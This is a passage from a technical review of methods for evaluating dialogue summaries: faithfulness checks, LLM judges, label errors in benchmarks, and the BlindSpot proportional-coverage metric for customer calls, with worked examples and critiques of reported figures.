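| The team will ship on Friday. | Turn 5, Dana: "we ship Friday" | Supported |
| Lee will fix the login bug by Thursday. | Turn 4, Lee: "I could probably fix it by Thursday" (turn 2 shows what "it" is) | Unsupported, because the hedge is gone |
| Dana said customers had complained. | Turn 3, Sam: "Customers are furious" | Unsupported, because the speaker is wrong |

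If $s_i$ is 1 when the conversation supports claim $i$ and 0 when it does not, the faithfulness of a summary with $M$ claims is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i .$$

Here it is 1/3. A checker that ignored the missing "probably" would make it 2/3. Many benchmarks use a stricter rule that counts a summary as faithful only if every claim in it is faithful, so the score is the smallest $s_i$. The example fails under that rule, as would a summary with one error in twenty sentences.

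As with completeness, the size of the units affects the score. "Dana said customers had complained" contains a true proposition, that customers had complained, and a false one, that Dana said so. The sentence about Lee also implies that there is a login bug, which is true. When these propositions are counted separately, the summary has five, of which the conversation supports three, so faithfulness is 60%.

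Splitting seems to matter less for the accuracy of the verdicts. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 break claims into atomic facts before ten detectors checked them, and no detector's average score over 12 datasets changed by more than half a point. But a claim can lose its meaning when a program extracts it from the text. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had a language model discard any that were unclear on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," which removed about 42% of the statements.

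The search for relevant turns has a similar weakness. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) cuts the conversation into five-line chunks and compares every fact from the summary with every chunk. If a chunk boundary fell between turns 2 and 4 of the shipping meeting, no chunk would show both that Lee could fix something and that it was the login bug.

### Three ways to decide whether a claim has support

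Entailment models score how well a passage supports a claim. *SAUCE* counts a fact as supported if any chunk of the source scores above 0.9. These models are small and need little compute, and a user can see which fact failed the check.

Question-answering methods generate questions from the summary, answer each one from both the summary and the source, and compare the answers. "Who said customers had complained?" gives "Dana" from the summary and "Sam" from the meeting, which shows that the summary names the wrong speaker. "When will Lee fix the login bug?" gives "Thursday" both times, so the comparison would probably miss the lost hedge.

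An LLM judge can read the whole conversation at once and follow an instruction such as "treat a dropped 'probably' as an error". It costs more, but still little for a single summary. Si and colleagues paid $15.30 to check about 1,200 claims with GPT-5.2, and $0.10 with their own detector, an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task.

Developers built most entailment and question-answering tools on news articles, so these tools can make errors on the pronouns and hypothetical remarks in conversations. Sung and colleagues measured this effect on an existing collection of telephone conversations, in which people had marked whether a short statement followed from what the speakers said. The table gives the share of statements that their entailment model classified correctly.

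| What the model compared with the statement | Pass mark | Statements that follow (%) | Statements that do not follow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage chosen by people | 0.90 | 88.4 | 63.6 |
| A passage chosen by people | 0.98 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| The whole conversation, in chunks | 0.90 | 92.2 | 39.7 |
| The whole conversation, in chunks | 0.98 | 85.0 | 61.4 |

With the whole conversation and the lower pass mark, the model accepted about 60% of the statements it should have rejected, probably because each extra chunk is another chance for a false match. Most of the wrongly accepted statements had swapped speakers or tenses. In one case, speaker A said of someone else, "he plays on MURPHY BROWN" (a television comedy), and the model accepted the statement that A plays on it. Some of the apparent mistakes may be faults in the collection, since its annotators had all agreed on only half of the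 statements they originally judged. Sung and colleagues still kept the 0.9 mark for their own metric because they cared more about recognising true statements, but a user who wants to catch distortions would choose a different mark.

The best-known entailment metric, SummaC, compares summary sentences with source sentences. Alison Wang (2025), in *Student Research Abstract*, tested it on dialogue summaries by two models, BART and Mistral, and judged it unreliable. Sung and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise telephone calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian from either good English translations or machine transcripts and translations full of errors. The errors had no consistent effect on SummaC's scores. For one version of the metric, the scores for Spanish differed from those for the other three languages by 40 to 60 points, although GPT-4o had written all the summaries in English from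 English text.

A steady score doesn't prove that a metric is good either. The faithfulness scores from *SAUCE* stayed above 90% whatever the input, because GPT-4o wrote vaguer summaries when the transcript was poor, and vague statements are easy to support. For example, the statement "The team discussed a release" would pass any check against the shipping meeting.

### How well detectors have done on conversations

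In *TOFUEVAL*, the first large comparison of detectors on longer dialogues, Tang and colleagues tested them against linguists' verdicts on summaries of interviews and council meetings. The selected results show how often each detector judged single sentences correctly, measured by balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. "Central" and "marginal" describe the topic the summary had to cover.

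| Detector | Interviews, central | Interviews, marginal | Meetings, central | Meetings, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (the version without extra training) | 66.1 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 80.6 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 53.9 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| AlignScore (a trained detector) | 69.2 | 76.2 | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| Vicuna-33B (LLM judge) | 51.0 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (LLM judge) | 61.6 | 68.9 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
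| GPT-4 (LLM judge) | 64.9 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 90.3 |

No detector reached 70% on central topics. Summaries of marginal topics contained more information from outside the conversation, and Tang and colleagues think this made the errors easier to spot, because an unfamiliar name or event stands out. The specialised tools caught a larger share of every type of error than the LLM judges, but GPT-4 was usually better overall because it raised fewer false alarms. GPT-4's verdicts also agreed almost perfectly across three runs (a kappa of at least 0.90), while Vicuna-13B's kappa was only 0.35 on interviews and 0.38 on meetings.

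SummaC does fairly well in this table, which seems to contradict the finding that it is unreliable on dialogue. This may be because Tang and colleagues set each specialised tool's pass mark using labelled summaries from the same benchmark, so SummaC only had to rank sentences similar to those used to set its pass mark. A company that applied a published pass mark to its own customer calls would be using one that was not set on similar data.

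These detectors are now mostly of historical interest. Si and colleagues tested later ones on a corrected sample of the same data, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. GPT-5.2 scored 85.4% on interviews and 79.8% on meetings, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 83.5% and 91.4%, and AlignScore scored 75.8% and 76.5%. Each sample had fewer than 90 claims, so a gap of a few points between two detectors could be due to chance. Macro-F1 scores also can't be compared directly with the balanced accuracies in the table.

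### Which errors LLM judges catch

Ramnath and colleagues gave four judges a harder test, using the 192 summaries of conversations with an assistant. Annotators had marked each kind of error in these summaries. The judges assessed every sentence five times, and the researchers combined the verdicts into one for each summary.

When asked whether a summary contained any hallucination-type error, with the researchers' own list of error types in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 68.4%, GPT-5 67.2%, Qwen2.5 32B 63.3% and Llama 3.1 70B 61.0%. The list helped only a little. When the prompt instead defined a hallucination as a sentence that contradicts the dialogue or adds to it, Claude scored 65.4%, GPT-5 66.1%, Qwen 60.1% and Llama 64.4%, so Llama did better without the list. GPT-5 did just as well with the error types from *FineSurE* as with the researchers' list. Identifying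 the faulty sentence was harder than detecting that a summary had an error, and no model exceeded 63.3% at it.

Ramnath and colleagues also asked about one kind of error at a time:

| Kind of error (balanced accuracy for whole summaries, %) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order of turns | 78.4 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Wrong speaker | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
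| Added explanation | 72.9 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| Opinion or report stated as fact | 78.0 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 57.4 |
| Wrong linking | 68.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |

All four judges were near chance on changed meaning, a category that includes exaggeration. In the shipping summary, the best of them would have a fair chance of detecting that Dana did not make the remark about customers, but little chance of flagging the loss of Lee's "probably". Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges tolerate changes of meaning more than the annotators did, so the low scores may reflect a difference in standards as much as a failure to detect the changes. Ramnath and colleagues also say they did little to refine their prompts.

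The weakness matters because newer systems make errors of this sort. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) classified 1,049 failures by meeting assistants that ran on GPT-5.2-chat and two older models. In 27% of them, the assistant paraphrased ambiguous wording too confidently, and in 13% it made a decision sound more final than it was.

A more recent judge did better on an easier test. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge 146 summaries of chats and meetings from the SummEdits benchmark, half of them labeled by humans as consistent with the conversation. Asked only for a verdict, it passed 91.1% of the consistent summaries and caught 76.0% of the inconsistent ones, a balanced accuracy of about 84%. The inconsistent summaries in SummEdits are correct ones that someone edited to introduce an error, whereas Llama 3.3 70B made the errors in Ramnath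 and colleagues' set unprompted. The rise from 68% to 84% therefore cannot all be credited to the newer model.

Asgari and colleagues then replaced the simple request with lists of yes-or-no checks, and failed any summary that failed a single check.

| Instruction to the judge | Consistent summaries passed (%) | Inconsistent summaries caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict | 91.1 | 76.0 |
| 3 checks | 86.3 | 77.4 |
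| 6 checks | 79.5 | 80.8 |
| 10 checks | 76.7 | 83.6 |

Adding more checks made the judge stricter, but its balanced accuracy fell to 80%. Much of this is because a summary had to pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good summaries, and the mistakes are independent, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of good summaries pass. The same calculation applies to a summary with ten propositions if the checker wrongly rejects one sound proposition in twenty. Under such a rule, long summaries will look less faithful than short ones even if their sentences are equally accurate.

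### Errors in the human labels

Every score above measures agreement with human labels, so mistakes in the labels affect the scores. Benchmarks often record one verdict for a whole summary and assume that "faithful" means every sentence is faithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators may instead pass a summary that is mostly right, because checking every sentence is tiring.

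To test this, they had five small and medium-sized open models judge each sentence of a summary as faithful (1) or not (0). They scored each summary by the minimum of these verdicts, which applies the strict rule, and by the mean, which gives partial credit. Then they compared how well the two scores correlated with the human label.

With a perfect judge and annotators who follow the strict rule, the minimum equals the human label and the correlation is 1. The mean must do worse. If each of $M$ sentences is independently faithful with probability $p$, its correlation with the label is

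$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{M\,p^{M-1}}{1+p+\dots+p^{M-1}}},$$

which is 0.89 for three sentences and $p = 0.8$. If the mean matches the labels as well as the minimum does, the annotators were not applying the strict rule.

Real judges make mistakes, which affect the minimum more than the mean. One false alarm in a three-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated, for each benchmark, the error rate below which the reasoning still holds. The limits were 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN (news summaries), 32.2% for AggreFact-Other (mainly answers to questions), and 50% for both DiverSumm (reports, scientific articles, news and some meetings) and HaluEval (news).

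The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks. With the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the mean had correlations of 0.47 on HaluEval and 0.41 on DiverSumm, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 for the minimum.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. To estimate the judges' error rates, an annotator labelled 25 summaries from each benchmark, 492 sentences in all. On AggreFact-Other, more than half of the sentences were fragments or unclear, which left 28. In Zhang and colleagues' detailed table, the 95% intervals for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN extend to between 22% and 26%, above the limit of 17.5%. This contradicts their statement that every error rate is below its limit even after allowing for sampling error. HaluEval does not have this problem, but its makers assumed that the reference summaries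 supplied with the news articles were faithful, and no annotator checked them.

The diagnostic also cannot show whether annotators are averaging over sentences or overlooking faulty ones. Suppose annotators apply the strict rule to three-sentence summaries with $p = 0.8$, but overlook each faulty sentence half the time. Even with a perfect judge, the mean would then correlate with their labels slightly better than the minimum would (0.63 against 0.62). In both cases annotators pass some faulty summaries. Clearer instructions might stop them from averaging, but if they are overlooking errors, they need more time or a second reader.

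The manual review is more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues selected summaries labelled "faithful" in which each of the five judges had flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful on AggreFact-CNN, 40% on AggreFact-Other, 7% on DiverSumm and 14% on HaluEval. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of them from each benchmark, looking at the sentences that all five judges had flagged.

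| Benchmark | Summaries reviewed | Flagged sentences | Unfaithful | Faithful | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 13 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| AggreFact-Other | 25 | 28 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| DiverSumm | 6 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| HaluEval | 25 | 27 | 24 | 1 | 2 |

The review confirmed 61 of the 78 flags. The annotators were the researchers themselves, and they labeled only flagged sentences, so they could tell what the judges had decided. Some confirmed errors were trivial, such as a leftover web link to football news. Others were serious, including a summary that said Barcelona led by six points when the article said the manager was six games from the title.

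Zhang and colleagues report a smaller study of conversation summaries in the paper's appendix. Linguists had judged whole sentences for *TOFUEVAL*, so the study checked whether those judgements had missed errors in parts of a sentence. A model split each sentence into an average of 4.7 propositions, and the five judges checked them. In 13.9% of the sentences that the linguists had passed, all five judges rejected at least one proposition. A manual review of ten such sentences found a real error in four. One said that a city would provide land for housing, when the council had only heard a recommendation to approve the terms. If four in ten is typical, about 6% of the sentences labelled faithful contain an error, but ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

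Lenient labels distort detectors' published scores. Suppose annotators pass 100 summaries, 10 of which contain an error. A perfect detector would flag those 10, and the benchmark would count them as false alarms. A detector that missed the same errors as the annotators would score higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high rank on such a benchmark shows that a detector agrees with human habits, not necessarily that it is accurate. They do not recalculate the rankings, and the effect on any one score depends on how many labels are wrong.

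### Whether the judges are too strict

The opposite explanation is that the human labels are mostly right and the models flag harmless wording. Zhang and colleagues' prompt told the judges to call a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, so some false flags were likely, and six of the ten *TOFUEVAL* flags were wrong. Asgari and colleagues saw the same tendency on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers and news summaries, where ten general checks passed only 41% of the responses that people had labelled faithful. One check, which forbade any inference beyond what the source directly supports, rejected about half of the faithful answers to questions.

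Corrections to the *TOFUEVAL* labels also support this. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 items from their 14 benchmarks, used four language models to find doubtful labels, and had people inspect 344 of them. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items, and 68 errors by the models. Their sample included 100 *TOFUEVAL* claims about interviews and 100 about council meetings. The linguists had labeled half of each set as supported and half as unsupported.

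| After correction | Supported | Unsupported | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 56 | 31 | 13 |
| Council meetings | 56 | 33 | 11 |

The number of supported claims rose in both sets, so at least some of the linguists' objections had been too strict. Across all the benchmarks, correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items dropped MiniCheck, a small specialised detector, from second place to fifth, behind larger general models.

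In news summaries, by contrast, the models' mistakes are mainly missed errors. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports how two reviewers judged cases from two benchmarks in which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the human label. When both models had flagged an error that the label missed, the reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. When both models had passed a summary that the label failed, the reviewers agreed with them in only 27 of 40. However, the reviewers read the models' reasons before deciding, and a well-written reason can make a doubtful objection look convincing. A fairer test would hide the reasons and mix in sentences that no model had flagged.

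Some of the dispute has no right answer because some sentences can be read in two ways. "The team will ship on Friday" is accurate if read as a report of the plan but misleading if read as a promise. Linguists working on *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) re-examined the council-meeting summaries in *TOFUEVAL* and marked sentences whose wording was too ambiguous to judge. They agreed fairly well on which sentences these were, with a kappa of about 0.73, although two experts had settled the final labels. The linguists' original agreement on whether sentences in those summaries were faithful had been only 0.34. A benchmark that allows "ambiguous" as a verdict can leave such sentences out of a detector's score, so that a detector doesn't score higher just because it shares the annotator's reading.

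## Comparing the make-up of a conversation with that of its summary

A summary can give a skewed picture of a conversation even when every statement in it is accurate. Suppose a customer spends 35 minutes of a call on a broken router and two minutes on a bill. A summary with one correct sentence about each would make the two problems look equally important. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not detect this distortion, and a company that used such summaries to count its customers' problems would overestimate the trouble with billing.

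To detect this kind of skew, researchers compare the make-up of the whole summary with that of its source. Louis and Nenkova (2013), in *Automatically Assessing Machine Summary Content Without a Gold Standard*, measured how far the word frequencies in a summary differed from those in the news articles it summarised. Averaged over 48 sets of articles, the differences ranked 58 summarising systems much as human Pyramid scores did (the correlation was −0.88, negative because smaller differences went with better scores). The method was much less dependable for single sets of articles, and Louis and Nenkova concluded that it would not be useful for judging summaries of an individual input. They also cite later work in which it did poorly on texts that express opinions.

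Other researchers compared groups of people instead of words. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) defines proportional representation, which requires each group's share of the summary to equal its share of the source. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to the speakers in US Supreme Court hearings and public debates. They called a summary unfair if any speaker received less than 80% of a proportional share. About 97% of GPT-4's summaries of court hearings were unfair by that rule, although the average shortfall per speaker was under five percentage points. The hearings had 3 to 10 speakers, and a short summary will almost always underrepresent at least one of them.

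### How BlindSpot works

In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) extended the comparison to 15 features of customer calls, which they call dimensions. Their method, BlindSpot, uses a fixed set of labels for each dimension. For example, the labels for "speaker" are "agent" (the company's employee) and "customer", and "topic" has 22 labels, from greetings to billing.

| Group | Dimensions |
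|---|---|
| Content | Type of named detail (such as dates or sums of money), topic, solution, repetition |
| Structure | Position in the call, length of turn, order of events |
| Speakers | Speaker, agent's action |
| Style | Complexity of language, disfluency (hesitations and false starts), politeness |
| Feeling | Sentiment, change of emotion, urgency |

GPT-4o labels every turn of the transcript in batches of 50, and an ordinary program determines each turn's speaker, position and length. The model under test then summarises the whole call, and a language model splits the summary into propositions. GPT-4o labels the propositions on the same dimensions as the turns. A proposition has no hesitations or position in the call, so for labels like these, GPT-4o finds the turns that express the proposition and the proposition takes their labels.

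For any one dimension, let $P(c)$ be the share of turns with label $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of propositions with that label. The fidelity gap is the total variation distance between the two sets of shares:

$$\text{fidelity gap} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |P(c) - Q(c)|$$

Label coverage is the share of the source's labels that also appear in the summary:

$$\text{label coverage} = \frac{\#\{c : P(c) > 0 \text{ and } Q(c) > 0\}}{\#\{c : P(c) > 0\}}$$

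If each of the three sentences in the shipping summary counts as one proposition, the one about customers' complaints is negative and the other two are neutral. The table compares their sentiment with that of the meeting's six turns. BlindSpot uses six sentiment labels, but three are enough here.

| Sentiment | Turns | Share of turns | Share of propositions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
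| Neutral | 1 and 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Positive | 5 and 6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The differences add up to 2/3, so the fidelity gap is 1/3. A third of the summary's propositions would therefore have to change from neutral to positive to match the meeting. Label coverage is 2/3 because two of the meeting's three labels appear in the summary.

These scores do not depend on whether the summary is accurate. Correcting "Dana said" to "Sam said" would leave both scores unchanged. If GPT-4o labelled only the wording of the propositions, an invented summary with one negative, one neutral and one positive statement would get a perfect sentiment score. BlindSpot therefore has to be used with a separate fact check.

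Mayilvaghanan and colleagues intend people to read the two scores together. High coverage with a large gap suggests the summary mentions everything but in the wrong proportions. Low coverage with a small gap suggests it keeps the main proportions but drops some of the rarer labels.

Their abstract describes coverage as the percentage of source labels omitted, but the formula counts the labels kept. An earlier version by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, from August 2025, contains the same error. It also defines the fidelity gap as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a different measure of distance, so its figures are not comparable with those in the November version.

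### Results for 2,500 calls

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 20 models on 2,500 real calls from 12 fields, including finance and healthcare. The average call lasted 37 minutes and had 317 turns. The models dated from July 2024 to May 2025 and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Nova and DeepSeek.

The average label coverage was 80.7% and the average fidelity gap was 0.268. Results varied far more between dimensions than between models, whose coverage ranged only from 78.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 82.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The averages also include sentiment, change of emotion, politeness and urgency, which the table leaves out.

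| Dimension | Label coverage (%) | Fidelity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 98.1 | 0.148 |
| Position in the call | 97.9 | 0.161 |
| Length of turn | 86.5 | 0.123 |
| Solution | 84.7 | 0.152 |
| Complexity of language | 83.2 | 0.199 |
| Topic | 77.5 | 0.237 |
| Disfluency | 68.6 | 0.184 |
| Agent's action | 67.5 | 0.476 |
| Repetition | 61.6 | 0.346 |
| Type of named detail | 53.7 | 0.385 |
| Order of events | not applicable | 0.729 |

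Models that compressed the calls more had larger fidelity gaps (a correlation of 0.72) and lower coverage (−0.62), but the relation depends heavily on a few models. The two Gemini models wrote by far the shortest summaries and had the largest gaps. Without them, the paper's model averages give a correlation of only about 0.3 between compression and the gap. Also leaving out Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model whose summaries were long but still poor, raises the correlation to nearly 0.6.

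GPT-4o also rated each summary's overall quality from 1 to 5. Models with higher ratings tended to have smaller gaps and higher coverage, but the correlations were modest (−0.46 and 0.48). Most models were rated about the same, with 16 of the 20 averaging between 4.61 and 4.87. Nova Pro had one of the highest average ratings, 4.85, but its label coverage was below average.

### What counts as covered

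A label counts as covered if the summary includes at least one item with that label. If a customer and an agent discuss ten sums of money and the summary gives one, the label "monetary" is covered. The 53.7% for named details therefore refers to types of detail, although Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude from it that summaries typically omit nearly half of all named entities. Summaries could lose far more than half of the individual names, dates and amounts in a call without lowering this score. Completeness would reflect those losses because it counts each key fact separately.

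The high score for position has a similar weakness. BlindSpot divides each call into fifths, which average about 63 turns. A summary scores 100% if it includes one proposition from each fifth, so the 97.9% does not rule out heavy losses in the middle of a call. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) compared summaries of debates with each speaker's contribution and found a strong position effect. When a single prompt was used for the whole debate, most models represented later speakers less well.

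To achieve full coverage, a summary also has to match labels that appear in only one turn. The labels for an agent's action include moments of silence and acknowledgements such as "uh-huh". If an agent says "uh-huh" once, the summary needs a proposition with that label, even though any sensible summary would leave it out. A single wrongly labelled turn among 317 can also add a label that the summary then has to match.

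The poor score for order of events needs even more care. BlindSpot compares the summary with an ideal in which every event has the label "in order". If a share $q$ of the labels are "in order" and all the shares add up to 1, then

$$\text{fidelity gap} = \frac{1}{2}\big[(1-q) + (1-q)\big] = 1 - q .$$

The average gap of 0.729 therefore means that about 27% of the labels were "in order". Mayilvaghanan and colleagues take this as evidence that models often change the sequence of events. But their labels for this dimension also include "omitted" and "added", so an event that the summary leaves out can increase the gap as much as one that it moves. They do not report the labels separately, and the score alone cannot show how often the models rearranged events.

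Reordering is not always a fault either. The three sentences of the shipping summary come mainly from turns 5, 4 and 3, in that order. Opening with the decision helps a busy reader, and does not mislead them as long as the wording doesn't imply that the decision came first.

### Turns, propositions and multiple labels

The fidelity gap compares shares of a conversation's turns with shares of its summary's propositions. A turn can be a single "yes" or more than 100 words long, whereas a proposition is normally one claim. Suppose a customer describes a fault in one long turn containing five facts, and ten short turns of "okay" and "right" follow. A summary that reports only the five facts draws all its propositions from one of the eleven turns, so the shares differ greatly even though the summary has lost nothing of value.

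Like completeness and faithfulness, the fidelity gap depends on how finely a model splits the text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found the same for another score of factual accuracy. BlindSpot instructs the model to make details of time and place separate propositions where appropriate. If the model split "The team will ship on Friday" into "The team will ship" and "The release is on Friday", the shipping summary would have four propositions, one negative and three neutral. Its fidelity gap for sentiment would rise from 0.33 to 0.42, even though the summary had not changed.

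On some dimensions, such as complexity of language, a turn can have several labels. The shares then need not add up to 1, so the fidelity gap no longer compares two proper distributions. Suppose a call has four turns, all labelled "clear", and two are also labelled "technical". The shares are 1 and 0.5. If every proposition in the summary is "clear" and none is "technical", the published formula gives a gap of 0.25. The paper's appendix, however, describes the distributions as normalised, which would mean rescaling the call's shares to 2/3 and 1/3 so that they add up to 1. The gap would then be 0.33. On other dimensions, such as solution, many turns have no label, and the shares can add up to less than 1.

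### Whether a summary should mirror its source

Even if the proportions could be measured perfectly, it would still be unclear whether they should match. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, give the example of a set of reviews, 67% of them positive. The positive reviews mostly repeat the same two points, while the negative reviews raise four different ones. A summary of these reviews could match their proportions only by repeating itself. Li and colleagues instead measure how much of each group's material the summary covers, so that one sentence can represent many similar reviews.

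Calls also contain plenty of repetition. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues reasonably point out that customers who keep repeating a complaint may be frustrated, and that a summary should not lose this information. But a summary can preserve it in a single proposition, such as "The customer asked for a refund five times", and comparing shares of propositions cannot reflect that.

*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) shows how a comparison of proportions can mislead. Steen and Markert used the total variation distance to compare the shares of male and female words in news articles with the shares in extracts from them. In one of their collections, female words made up 14% of the gendered words in sports articles and 49% in family articles. One program took six random sentences from each sports article but only one from each family article. Another deliberately chose sentences with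 male words from sports articles and sentences with female words from family articles. The distance was 0.14 for the first program and 0.10 for the second, so the first program's preference for sport looked like a bias against women.

The same could happen with calls. If agents do most of the greeting and identity checking, a summariser that sensibly skips those parts will seem to neglect agents. Steen and Markert solved their problem by making versions of the same article with different names, pronouns and titles, and testing whether a person's gender affected their inclusion. Gender had little effect on what the models selected. Researchers could test call summaries similarly, for instance with two copies of a call that differ only in whether the agent or the customer proposes the solution.

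A study of proportions also needs a baseline, because even an unbiased selection will differ from the source by chance, so a gap above zero is not by itself evidence of bias. For position, each fifth of a call contains about a fifth of the turns. If 25 propositions each came from one turn chosen at random, the average fidelity gap would be about 0.16, almost exactly the 0.161 that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured. This baseline depends on the number of propositions in the summaries, which they do not report, and it would change if propositions drew on several turns, as they can.

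Li and colleagues included a baseline of randomly chosen sentences. On product reviews, 13 language models scored between 0.068 and 0.088 for unequal coverage of positive, neutral and negative reviews, only slightly worse than the baseline's 0.062. On news articles for and against a claim, the models scored between 0.112 and 0.142, while the baseline scored only 0.018. The models therefore added little imbalance when summarizing reviews but a great deal when summarizing news articles.

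Summaries written by people would provide another baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that human summaries of product and restaurant reviews often failed their proportionality rule too. Whether people did worse than GPT-3.5 depended on how a program matched the summary to the reviews. On product reviews, 95% of the human summaries and 68% of GPT-3.5's failed when the program matched words, compared with 92% of the human summaries and 93% of GPT-3.5's when it used a language-model score. BlindSpot does not compare the models with people, so its results do not show whether the models distort calls more than call-centre employees would in their notes.

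Proportional shares are only one possible target. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* explicitly avoids recommending any single standard, and Zhang and colleagues let users set any distribution. A company that mainly needed to know how each call ended could ask for half of each summary to concern the outcome, and measure how far the summaries depart from that.

### The corrective prompt

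Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used their results to write a prompt that lists the tendencies to correct. In it, they ask for material from all parts of the call, in the original order, including identity checks, rapport-building and closing remarks. They also ask for more dates, amounts and case numbers, all significant repetition, and interjections such as "hmm" where they are meaningful. They tried the prompt on nine of the models. Compression in the table is the transcript's length divided by the summary's, so a lower figure means a longer summary.

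| Model | Change in label coverage (points) | Change in fidelity gap | Change in judge score | Compression before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.87 | −0.047 | −0.15 | 17.3 → 7.3 |
| Nova Pro | +4.97 | −0.034 | −0.29 | 31.2 → 11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +4.34 | −0.036 | −0.37 | 20.8 → 8.8 |
| Nova Lite | +3.70 | −0.027 | −0.24 | 25.3 → 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +2.72 | −0.032 | −0.41 | 22.9 → 16.7 |
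| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.66 | −0.022 | −0.51 | 18.8 → 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | +2.46 | −0.019 | −0.08 | 17.7 → 17.6 |
| o4-mini | +2.09 | +0.003 | −0.36 | 21.3 → 34.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +1.51 | −0.019 | −0.07 | 20.8 → 21.0 |

The reported average gain in coverage is 3.59 points, though the nine figures average 3.37. Coverage rose for every model, and the fidelity gap fell for all but o4-mini. Six models wrote much longer summaries, in several cases more than twice as long, and gained about 4 points of coverage on average, while the other three gained about 2. Extra length probably explains part of the improvement, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini did better on both measures with summaries almost the same length as before.

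It is less clear that the summaries became more useful. The prompt lists many of the labels that BlindSpot counts, so a model that follows it will score higher almost automatically. The judge scores fell for all nine models. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues suggest that automatic judges are often insensitive to gains in coverage. But their instructions to the judge included checking for irrelevant information, and a judge could reasonably lower the score of a summary that mentions identity checks and hesitations.

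One of the paper's examples supports the judge. A customer complains to an agent about a leaking product with mismatched parts. Nova Pro's original summary mentions that the customer will not pay for a second unit until the agent's company resolves the problem. The new summary is nearly twice as long and adds that the customer was grateful and the agent sympathetic, but it omits the withheld payment, which the company would surely want to know about.

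### Conflicting results and the checking of labels

The paper's appendix includes a more detailed table for the same 20 models, and many of its figures differ from the main results. Label coverage in the appendix table is the same for position, turn length, repetition and type of named detail, but lower for the other dimensions, often by a wide margin.

| Dimension | Label coverage in the main table (%) | Label coverage in the detailed table (%) |
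|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Topic | 77.5 | 48.5 |
| Agent's action | 67.5 | 42.9 |
| Solution | 84.7 | 36.4 |
| Complexity of language | 83.2 | 25.8 |

Both tables give the overall average as 80.7%, but the 13 dimensions in the detailed table average only 57.4%. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues do not explain the difference. Apart from disfluency, the tables disagree on exactly the dimensions for which GPT-4o also labelled the summary's own wording. A plausible explanation is that the main table may instead use labels that propositions inherited from their source turns. If so, the 81% measures which kinds of turn the summaries drew on, and gives little information about whether the summaries' wording kept the character of those turns. For example, "Customers had complained" would inherit the label of Sam's angrier remark, however much the summary had softened it.

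GPT-4o's labels have had only a limited check. One annotator with training in call-centre analysis reviewed the labels on 1,000 pairs of turns and propositions and accepted 93.7% of them. The annotator could see each label before judging it, which tends to raise agreement, and there was no second annotator to show how much two people would disagree. The paper does not report accuracy for each dimension, though it notes that subjective ones such as politeness did slightly worse.

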